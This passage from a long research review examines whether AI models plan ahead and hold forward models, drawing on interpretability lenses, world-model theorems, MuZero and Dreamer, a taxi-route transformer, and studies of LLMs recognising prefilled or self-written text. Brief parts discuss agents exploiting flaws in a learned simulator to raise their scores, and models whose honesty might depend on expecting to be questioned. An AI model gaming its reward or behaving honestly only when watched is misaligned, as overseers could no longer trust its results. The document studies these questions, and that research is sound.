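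Explaining the training result doesn't require a forecast either. If the trained model acted honestly because it expected the question, its expectation was wrong in every test. A simpler explanation is that training strengthened certain concepts in these situations, and that the model uses them both to answer questions and to choose actions. To compare the two explanations, one could tell the model that nobody will question it. If its honesty depended on expecting a question, it should then act less honestly.

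The lens therefore finds concepts that the model can use, which may concern the past, the present or the future. A planned rhyme represents a later word, whereas "spider" is an inference about the sentence the model has just read. Only further experiments on a particular concept can show which kind it is.

### Critics of the lens

Nanda replicated the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and accepts that models keep intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. He expects the lens to miss many concepts, especially those without a single-token name, and to produce false positives. He thinks these errors matter more when researchers use the lens to change a hidden state than when they only use it to read one. He considers the lens most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test by other means.

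Much of the wider criticism concerns consciousness. The paper compares the concepts found by the lens to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), objects that this makes the lens an unfalsifiable measure of consciousness. That objection doesn't affect the swaps, because they could have failed. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another in 192 trials, and the model gave the matching answer in only 76.

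Dehaene and Naccache (2026) helped develop the workspace theory, and in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* they find the parallels impressive. But they note that brain activity sustains itself, while a transformer processes information only "in a reactive mode", meaning that it does nothing until it receives input. A system that is reactive in this sense can still anticipate, because once prompted it can represent a later state and act on it. Dehaene and Naccache also acknowledge that a model that keeps writing forms a loop through its own text. A reasoning model can therefore continue working on a problem for thousands of tokens without new input from anyone else.

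### Why the horizons differ

These studies seem to disagree about how far ahead reasoning models look because they measure different things. How early something can be read from a model's internal state seems to depend more on how much computation it still requires than on how many words away it is. A transformer can complete only a limited number of successive steps before writing each token. Answering a common-sense question may take one or two steps, while counting a long list takes many.

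The limit also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B reliably worked out only one arithmetic operation before its chain of thought, but when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately, the lens gave 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. The models differ in size, but Opus also had no chance to write out its steps. When a model is about to write them out, computing them all in advance would help little.

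A disposition, such as whether to refuse a request, takes less computation than a worked-out answer. Refusal depends largely on the request and the tone of the chain of thought so far, and there are only two possible outcomes. A probe can therefore predict it correctly 80 percent of the time even if the model hasn't prepared any later sentences. Predicting the rest of the chain is harder, because many different chains can lead to the same refusal.

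Random sampling also limits prediction. Because the program hasn't yet drawn the later tokens, even a perfect forecast could give only the probability of each ending. This is one reason Kortukov and colleagues had their probes predict probabilities.

The Jacobian lens can't show how far ahead a model might plan. Gurnee and colleagues computed it from passages of 128 tokens, while Qwen3-32B's reasoning chains in Xu and colleagues' study averaged more than 7,000. The computation therefore leaves out any effect that appears only thousands of tokens later, although the lens may still detect a long-term plan if the same concepts also affect nearby words.

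None of these experiments changes a predicted disposition inside the model and then follows the effects through a whole chain of thought. A researcher could take a chain that might still end in either compliance or refusal, leave the text so far unchanged, and push the hidden state towards refusal at a single sentence. As with planned rhymes, the result would be evidence of preparation only if the intermediate steps changed as well as the ending, for example if reasons for refusing appeared before the model stated a decision.

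## Predicting what an action would do

A probe can predict that an AI system will refuse a request without any information about what would happen if the system complied. A forward model would have to predict the consequences of either choice, even one the system would never make. Some theorists argue that any highly capable agent must have such a model, whatever its design. They rely mainly on two theorems, from 1970 and 2025, that prove quite different things.

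### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, study a regulator that responds to the state of some system, as a control tower responds to the positions of aircraft. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome z. The regulator is successful if its outcomes vary as little as possible, measured by their entropy:

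H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

This is zero when the outcome is always the same.

A regulator isn't optimal if, in the same state, it sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another, because it could lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common overall. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss. This leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model because the regulator's actions then mirror the system's states.

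A heating system's rule might be to heat the room when the weather is cold, do nothing when it is mild, and cool the room when it is hot. Like the table of moves for noughts and crosses, the rule doesn't describe what would happen if the system did something else, such as heating the room on a hot day.

Under this definition, even a regulator that always takes the same action counts as a model if that action gives the same outcome in every state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model must make predictions that represent parts of the system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a newer version of the theorem for agents whose states change as they interact with the world. It shows that an observer can interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment,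 but not that this is the only or the most useful interpretation.

### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is a full forward model, with an entry for every action in every state. They prove that a sufficiently general agent's choices determine such an estimate.

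The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states where the agent always sees the current state. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another must never change.

Goals consist of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

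For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random.

To recover a probability, a researcher offers the agent two bets and looks only at its first action. Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes, a figure the researcher doesn't know. The robot has to press a green or red button, then push the door ten times, closing it whenever it opens. If it chose green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it chose red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The table gives the robot's chances of success.

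| k | Green: door opens at most k times | Red: door opens more than k times | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect agent switches from red to green at k = 7. The researcher's estimate is (7 − ½)/10, or 0.65, which is close to the true 0.7. With 100 pushes, the switch would come at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. A less reliable agent gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, for example, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

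The theorem gives a limit on the error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P̂ is the estimate and P the true probability. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each push. For a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.145 with ten pushes and at most 0.046 with 100. With 100 pushes, an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible has the same error limit as a perfect agent with ten. Success on long goals is therefore strong evidence even if the agent often fails. But the agent can still be badly wrong, in relative terms, about rare events.

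The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If a robot's only goal is to open a door on its next attempt, and it can either push or pull, it needs to know only which is more likely to work. If it pushes, pushing might work 90 percent of the time and pulling 10 percent, or both might work 1 percent of the time, in which case either choice is optimal. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limit on any single probability.

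The theorem covers actions that an agent would normally avoid, but only because it assumes that the agent can pursue goals that require them. For example, a robot that normally avoids pushing doors must still be able to push one 100 times if given that goal. An agent with a single fixed goal may need far less information. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* calculates how much a researcher could learn from the best policy for one reward. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the answer is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, while a full description of that world requires 1,900 separate probabilities. The Sokoban agent has a single fixed goal, so the theorem gives no reason to expect more than the partial transition model that Taufeeque and colleagues found in it.

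Richens and colleagues tested their recovery method on agents in randomly generated worlds of this size. For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover. But these agents already had an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment doesn't show that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

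### Whether the agent consults the model

The main objection is that researchers may be able to recover a model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent never consults one. An agent could in principle use a giant table that lists an action for every goal and every history. For the door, the table would contain "red" up to k = 6 and "green" from 7 onwards, with no entry for 0.7. The researcher's procedure calculates that number, much as a probe can do a calculation that the network doesn't. Richens and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

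Defenders can reply that a table would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (Cifuentes 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). An agent with limited memory would do better to store 0.7 once and work out each answer from it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth makes a related argument about the older theorem, that a regulator must construct an internal model if it has to pass its information through a narrow enough bottleneck.

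This reply is plausible for agents with very broad abilities. But the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of goals for each probability, and a table could easily cover those. Limited memory and the way training works push agents to store a compact model, but the theorem assumes neither.

Later work has relaxed other assumptions. Cifuentes extends the result to worlds that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose partly at random, although for these agents the failure rate must be below one half and the estimate is less precise. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also covers partly hidden worlds, provided that the agent can return to the start and try again. These extensions bring the theorem closer to real agents, but they still concern only what can be inferred from an agent's choices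 and don't explain how it makes them.

### Systems with a built-in forward model

When engineers build the forward model themselves, they know where it is and how the system uses it. The main designs differ in what they predict.

MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without a programmed model of their rules. It turns the current position into a hidden state. Given that state and a possible move, a trained function predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. Other outputs estimate how good each state is and which moves are worth considering. MuZero uses these predictions to search through many lines of play before each move. It is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, so the hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board. The model can treat two positions as the same if they differ only in ways that never affect the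 result.

The Dreamer systems make fuller predictions and use them differently. Their hidden states must contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent sees and the rewards it receives. *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts Dreamer with PlaNet, an earlier system that uses its learned model to plan. Dreamer instead learns a policy from imagined sequences of states. When it acts, it follows that policy without comparing possible futures, so it relies on the forward model mainly during training. Learning from model-generated experience goes back to Dyna, a 1991 design by Richard Sutton in which a learned model supplements the agent's real experience.

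Some recent robot systems learn mainly from video. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, first trained on more than a million hours of internet video, most of which had no record of actions. Its developers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements. It predicts a compact description of the next scene rather than the image itself. When the robot has to move an object, it is given a picture of the desired result. The system predicts the results of many sequences of movements and selects the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the picture. The robot makes one movement, then observes the scene again and replans.

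These models are usually least reliable for actions their own policies would not choose, because those actions are rare in the training data. In a 2018 experiment, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but this didn't work in the real game. Because the agent was trained to get high scores, it learned to exploit errors in the model that raised its score.

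MuZero has a similar weakness. Jinke He and colleagues concluded in 2023 that its model couldn't reliably evaluate policies unlike those it had learned from. MuZero partly avoids the problem by concentrating its search on moves that its trained policy already favours, where the model is more accurate. A system can therefore play extremely well even if its forward model is accurate for only a small part of what it could do.

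### The Manhattan taxi network

A network trained only to predict the next token might also learn the results of actions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with taxi journeys in Manhattan. They trained transformers without a map, on sequences that listed a starting point, a destination and the direction of each turn between them, such as north, north-west, east.

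The most accurate network, trained on random walks through the streets, chose a legal turn 99 percent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from the routes it generated, it looked nothing like Manhattan. The network's performance also fell sharply when they forced the taxi to take detours. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". For two years, this was a leading example of a network that performed well without a coherent model of its world.

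In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the hidden states of the same random-walk network and found a largely accurate map. For 99.6 percent of the intersections they tested, they could tell from the hidden state, at least 90 percent of the time, that the taxi was there. To test whether the network used this information, they chose two intersections next to the same destination, each requiring a different turn to get there. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted the vector for that intersection from the hidden state and added the vector for the second. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the second intersection. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8 percent of the time when they used random intersections.

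They then tested the streets, the part that corresponds to a forward model. They inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the network a legal move and checked which intersection's vector strengthened most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent. In a separate test, probes recovered the correct next intersection for 89.2 percent of legal moves from intersections they hadn't trained on. Because these tests cover all the legal moves from an intersection, not just the one the network prefers, they are good evidence for the fourth of the five claims about looking ahead.

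The network seems to use this knowledge mainly to keep track of where it is. After each move, it works out its new position from the previous one, as the brain might use commands it has already sent to estimate where the hand is now. It chooses the next move by combining two simpler signals: the vector for the current intersection, which favours the legal turns there, and a "goal compass", which favours turns towards the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Neither signal requires the network to simulate several moves and compare where they lead.

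The network failed the earlier tests despite its accurate map because it has to store vectors for 4,516 intersections in a small part of its hidden state, where many of them overlap. Usually the signal for the correct intersection is strong enough for the network to choose a legal turn. On unusual journeys, that signal weakens and interference from other intersections grows, so the network may choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. The test journeys started a median of 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training. The worst cases came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. Such positions made up 0.1 percent of those in training but 5.4 percent of those in the test.

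Training limited the damage from confusing intersections by giving similar vectors to those with the same legal turns. If the network confuses two places where a taxi can go only north or east, its next turn will still be legal, and it can use earlier positions to correct the mistake.

To confirm the explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the vector for the correct intersection after every move. The share of test journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. In the detour test, where a program forces an unlikely legal move three-quarters of the time, the success rate rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

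Another of the 2024 tests checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection. The network failed for 94 of the 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, but its hidden state contained the correct intersection in every case. The failures occurred during the continuations. Behaviour alone couldn't distinguish an inaccurate map from an accurate one that the network sometimes used incorrectly.

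The 2024 conclusion holds up better for networks that saw only efficient routes:

| Training routes | Intersections reliably readable | Next intersections correctly recovered by probes | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with some variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The network in the first row is smaller than the others, but those in the second and third rows are the same size, so the difference in their results suggests that a network learns what an action does by seeing it often enough. Shortest paths contain few wrong turns, so they provide little information about where a wrong turn leads.

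The training objective matters too. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk networks, one of which also had to predict its own next hidden state, using the method of Teoh and colleagues. With this added objective, probes could recover 94.8 percent of next intersections, up from 81.9 percent. Success with detours hardly changed, rising from 77.5 to 78.5 percent. This is further evidence that improving a network's map doesn't necessarily improve its navigation.

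### Language models as simulators

Yann LeCun has argued that models that generate text one token at a time lack world models in principle, a position that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as contested. The taxi network is a counterexample, at least for a small world with fixed rules, because it learned the effects of moves from next-token prediction alone. A language-model agent that runs commands on a computer acts in a much larger world, where many effects are hidden.

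Researchers call a language model that predicts the result of an action a language world model. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines its task as

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | d, hₜ, aₜ)

where d is a description of the environment, hₜ the history so far, aₜ the action and ôₜ₊₁ the predicted response. An agent can use such predictions to plan. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) cites SimuRA, a system that simulates candidate actions with a language model before it acts. That system's designers built in the comparison, but agents also make such predictions in their own chains of thought.

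*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured how accurate these predictions were. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to simulate environments. On command-line tasks, they selected the turns in which the model's chain of thought predicted the computer's response, and compared each prediction with the actual response. Accuracy was 69.9 percent before the training and 78.3 percent after it. In one example from before the training, the model wrongly expected a system to route a message before checking its recipient, and ran out of time trying approaches that couldn't work.

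The developers regard this as direct evidence that the model performs better because it predicts before it acts, but the comparison is less conclusive. It includes only turns in which the model chose to make a prediction, and one version's predictions may have been harder than the other's. It also includes only actions the agent took, so it doesn't show whether the agent was right about the ones it rejected. For a stricter test, researchers could ask the agent to predict the results of several commands, including some it would avoid, and run each one on a separate copy of the virtual computer. To find out whether the predictions guide the agent's choices, they could replace one in the chain of thought and see whether the next command changes to match.

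A model may correctly predict the response to an action but miss much of what the action did. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer but may produce no informative output. A model could correctly predict an empty response without accounting for the deletion, and the mistake would appear only when a later command needed the file. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the full state of a realistic environment may not fit in a prompt, so a model given a fixed selection of files may not have the file that determines the result.

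Such errors matter more when developers train agents on predicted results. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), a language model estimates the result of running the agent's solution, because running it is slow and expensive. This simulator uses the same underlying model as the agent. Training then favours solutions with high predicted scores, whether or not they would work. An agent trained this way could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did with the imagined monsters.

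## Predicting the effects of one's own output

An agent could catch some of a simulator's mistakes by comparing each prediction with what happens after it acts. The clearest examples of this comparison come from animals, and they show what researchers would need to find in a language model.

### Efference copy in animals

An animal's movements change what it senses. When a fly turns right, the image of its surroundings moves left across its eyes, just as it would if the surroundings turned and the fly stood still. The brain can tell the two cases apart using an efference copy, an internal copy of the movement command that also helps it estimate where a moving hand is. Pezzulo and colleagues describe how sensory systems use this copy to weaken or cancel the effects of the animal's own actions, so the signals that remain are more likely to come from outside.

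A mechanism of this kind is a comparator. It has three parts: a prediction, an incoming signal and the mismatch between them.

mismatch = incoming signal − predicted signal

In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt tested the idea by turning a fly's head upside down and fixing it there. The fly walked in circles, which it should not have done if flies simply ignored moving images while walking. A comparator that subtracts the predicted image motion from the actual motion explains the circling. When the fly turns 10 degrees to the right, the predicted image motion is −10 degrees. Normally the image moves by that amount, so the mismatch is zero. With the head upside down, the image moves by +10 degrees and the mismatch is 20 degrees. The fly responds as if the world were turning right, and turns further right to follow it.

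Electric fish show that an animal can learn to predict the sensory effects of its own output. These fish sense their surroundings through electric fields, but they also produce electric pulses that stimulate their own sensors. In 1981, Curtis Bell used a drug that silenced the electric organ but left the brain's command to it intact. He delivered an artificial pulse after each command for several minutes, then stopped. The command alone now produced a response in sensory cells that was roughly the opposite of their response to the pulse, so the two would have largely cancelled out if the pulse had arrived.

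The same mechanism may explain why people can't tickle themselves. In a 1999 experiment by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert, participants moved a robot with one hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked their other palm with foam. When the researchers delayed the second robot by a fraction of a second, participants found the touch more ticklish, although they were still causing it. The touch no longer arrived when the brain predicted it, so the brain cancelled less of the sensation.

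### What training rewards

Pretraining does not reward a language model for predicting the effects of its outputs, because its predictions never change the text it reads. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) describe such a network as a passive observer. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* suggests a possible exception, in which a network might start to detect its own words in the training text as more of that text comes from language models. But those words would come from earlier models and would not be a response to anything the network had just done.

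Pretraining rewards a simpler comparison, between a network's predictions and text that other people wrote. An unexpected word can signal a change of topic or an unusual author, so a network that detects its prediction errors can adjust its confidence in its predictions of the words that follow.

The situation changes in post-training, the training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model continues text it generated itself, called on-policy text, and it could benefit from detecting that the text is its own. G. and Lindsey predicted that a model that detects this would be more confident when continuing its own text and would settle on a plan earlier.

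### Confidence on the model's own text

The entropy of a language model's next-token probabilities measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Conant and Ashby used the same measure for a regulator's outcomes. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two are equally likely. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers. On web pages, the median was 1.74 nats, about the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

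That contrast exaggerates the effect of authorship, because chat answers and web pages are different kinds of text. In a fairer test, five models answered the same 20 questions, and each model's entropy was measured on all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the result doesn't depend on one model writing unusually predictable text. The pattern held when all five models answered as a pirate.

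The advantage was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. To see when the advantage appears in training, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3 32B, which has public versions from each stage. The table compares each version's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on other models' text.

| Latest training stage | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without chat formatting |
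|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About the same | About the same |
| Supervised training on example answers | Lower | Higher |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Lower, by slightly more | Lower, by more |

The advantage therefore appeared before the model had learned from the results of its own outputs. Supervised training and DPO can both use text that people or other models wrote. This weakens the idea that a model must experience the consequences of its actions before it treats its own text differently. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models gain a related ability, detecting concepts that researchers plant in their hidden states, only after post-training, and that DPO can produce it.

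Lower entropy also doesn't require the model to identify the author. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and a long run of such tokens might be enough to lower its entropy.

### Input surprise

The surprise of an incoming token, S, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is also the token's loss in pretraining. When a program samples tokens from the model's own probabilities, their average surprise equals the entropy, H. The excess surprise, S − H, therefore measures how much more or less surprising a token was than the average under those probabilities.

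To measure its effect, G. and Lindsey kept the text fixed and added one next token, choosing from 20 different points in the model's ranking, from very likely to unlikely. They then measured the entropy H′ of the following prediction. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

Here, a is the sensitivity to excess surprise, and β is the change when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. The value of a was similar for chat prompts and web pages, and for the base model, but β was strongly negative for chat prompts and near zero otherwise.

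Suppose the entropy is 1 nat, with invented values of 0.2 for a and −0.3 for β. A token with a probability of 5 percent has a surprise of about 3 nats, so its excess surprise is about 2. The entropy changes by 0.2 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and rises to 1.1 nats. A token with the expected surprise of 1 nat would instead lower the entropy from 1 to 0.7 nats. If β were zero, as it nearly was for web pages, the entropy after these two tokens would be 1.4 and 1.0 nats, respectively.

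The negative β may simply arise because the chat measurements come from the end of the prompt, and uncertainty may usually fall after the first word of an answer.

The steering experiment is more informative. G. and Lindsey averaged the hidden states for tokens with similar surprise, then pushed the model's hidden state towards one of these averages without changing the text. Pushing towards high surprise raised the output's entropy, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The fifth claim requires this kind of intervention because a probe alone could have identified the wrong signal. The hidden state also encodes the model's own entropy, but steering along that representation changed the output by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats.

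Surprise and confidence are linked even before post-training. When a program picks the base model's most likely tokens more often than sampling from the model's probabilities would, the text is less surprising than expected and the model's entropy gradually falls. Pretraining therefore teaches a network to compare incoming tokens with its earlier predictions, regardless of who wrote the tokens.

High-surprise tokens are probably more often rare words, so the averages in the steering result may encode word rarity as well as a mismatch. Putting the same words in expected and unexpected places avoids this problem.

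### Committing to a topic

G. and Lindsey used pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other specified it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). They first sampled 50 answers to each of eight open prompts. For every prompt, the post-trained Llama model's answers covered a narrower range of topics than the base model's, and its most common topic came up more often.

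They then began the model's answer with a prefill, such as "Haggis is". Entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after the open prompt, where the model would probably have chosen another food, than after the specific prompt. The post-trained model showed this difference in all eight cases. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed an otherwise open question.

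The result fits the idea that the post-trained model had already settled on a topic and that the prefill conflicted with it. But the prompts also set different tasks, and describing haggis may lead to a more standard answer. A useful control would be a prefill that names the model's favourite food. If conflict with a plan is the cause, this prefill should raise the entropy much less.

### Asking the model about a prefill

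The same Llama model can also report prefills in words. G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer and say whether it had been prefilled.

To find out what the verdict depends on, the researchers patched the model's stored representations of the user's question, which attention retrieves later. They replaced those for the open prompt with those for the specific prompt and left the stored representations of the answer unchanged.

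| User's question | Model's answer | Patched-in question | Usual verdict | Verdict after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | The model's own choice | Describe haggis | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Think of a food | Begins with the prefill "Haggis is" | Describe haggis | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The false alarm in the first row occurred in all eight topic areas, although the timing of the patch that produced it varied. The researchers tested the second row in the five areas where the model reliably detected short prefills. The patch reduced the probability of the verdict "prefilled", which had ranged from 56 to 99 percent, to below 1 percent in four areas and to 16 percent in the fifth. It worked even when they applied it after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis.

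G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores an intention at the tokens of the question and compares it with the answer. A simpler explanation is that the patch changes which question the model retrieves. An answer about apples looks out of place after a request to describe haggis, even if the model never intended anything. Patching the last word of a line of verse raised the same problem. Separating the two explanations would require a patch that changes the planned topic but not the question.

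The verdict also seems to be independent of the surprise signal. The researchers split the patch's effect into a component along the directions that encode surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The first component alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder flipped it as fully as the whole patch. Llama therefore seems to use one mechanism to adjust its confidence as it reads and another when someone asks about a prefill.

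### Planting an intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) came closer to changing a model's intention without changing the question. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident.

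In other runs, Lindsey added a vector for the concept "bread" to the hidden states at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model now accepted the word as intentional more often, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Two controls support the idea that it was checking the word against an earlier state:

- A vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the hidden state isn't enough.
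- Adding the "bread" vector after the prefilled word, at the question about whether it was an accident, did not have the same effect either. The concept had to be present before the word.

The effect was strongest in layers slightly more than halfway through the model. In another experiment, the model had to name a planted concept while reading an unrelated sentence, and it did this best when the concept was planted about two thirds of the way through. Planting the concept there didn't make the model accept the prefilled word, so reporting a planted thought and checking a word against an earlier state seem to use different mechanisms.

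### Whether the model predicts an effect

The "intention" in this experiment may be just the model's earlier prediction of the next token. Lindsey suggests that the model uses attention to compare the word in the answer with this stored prediction. If so, the model does check its output against a prediction, but that prediction is the token distribution it had to compute anyway.

A language model's output comes back to it as the same token, so it needs no forward model to compare what it produced with what it receives. An electric fish has a harder problem. Its brain has to learn how a motor command leads to an electric sensation, because the two are different kinds of signal.

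A separate program draws each token, so the network receives the chosen token only when it arrives as input. A token with a probability of 5 percent comes up one time in 20 without any interference, so one surprising word can't reveal a prefill. A longer passage gives better evidence, because text by someone else is usually more surprising than the model's probabilities imply, while the model's own text, on average, is not.

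Low surprise can't fully explain how models identify their own writing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked a Llama model whether it had written various short texts. The model gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, but close to zero for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. It had memorized the famous texts and read them with very low entropy, so if it had relied on low surprise alone, it would have claimed them as its own.

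The model also failed to recognize some text it had written. G. had it write summaries as various characters, then asked it in its default assistant role whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. It seems to recognize how the assistant usually writes rather than keep track of what it has written.

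A closer analogy to efference copy would be predicting an effect that is separate from the output, such as a user's reply. Suppose a user answers "No" in two conversations, first to an offer that people usually accept and then to one that they usually refuse. If the model predicts replies and compares its predictions with the actual replies, its hidden state should contain a larger mismatch signal in the first conversation, and changing that signal should alter the model's next message. None of these studies of language models tests this.

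### Prefills in newer models

G. and Lindsey tested Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, on simple questions. Agents now work through long tasks in which their own text alternates with files and program output, so results from short conversations may not apply to them.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one experiment, they chose harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the other side as if the model had written it. When asked about it afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. With the most favourable prompt, it detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning.

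Models rarely mentioned a prefill unless someone asked. Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and had 14 models continue them. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 pointed out a replacement. These models either don't check routinely or don't report what they find.

When models answered correctly, they often relied on clues an outsider could also use. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it. In transcripts of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to identify a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the programming transcripts as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written.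 A model that compared the text with a record of its intentions shouldn't make these mistakes, but a model may have such a record and not use it to answer this question.

### Agents that learned to check an echo

The most complete comparator that a network has learned without explicit design emerged in a much smaller system. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small recurrent networks to cooperate. Each agent had a private state with three possible values, which it saw only at the first of ten steps. To earn the full reward, each had to choose actions that depended on both agents' states, so they had to communicate. At each step, an agent could send one of six symbols, with a small penalty, or stay silent. The symbols had no preset meanings, and each pair developed its own code.

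Each agent also received an echo of its last message. A quarter of the time, noise replaced the symbol with a random one. A wrong echo therefore meant that the partner might have received the wrong message, and that repeating the original might be worthwhile.

In all ten training runs, agents were more likely to speak after a wrong echo than after a correct one. The average increase was 12 percentage points, though it varied widely between runs. The partner, which had not sent the message, showed no such increase.

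Wu and Xiao then forced an error in the echo under several training conditions and measured how much the error raised the agent's probability of speaking at the next step.

| Feedback during training | Increase in speaking after a forced error |
|---|---|
| Echo of the agent's own message | 23.1 percentage points |
| No echo | About 0 |
| The agent's own message from an unrelated episode | About 0 |
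| Both agents' messages, unlabelled and in random order | 23.5 percentage points |

The third row shows that agents respond to feedback about the message they have just sent, not to just any stream of symbols. In the last condition, the agents had to work out which of the two symbols was theirs. They also responded to a forced error in the partner's symbol, but by only 7 percentage points.

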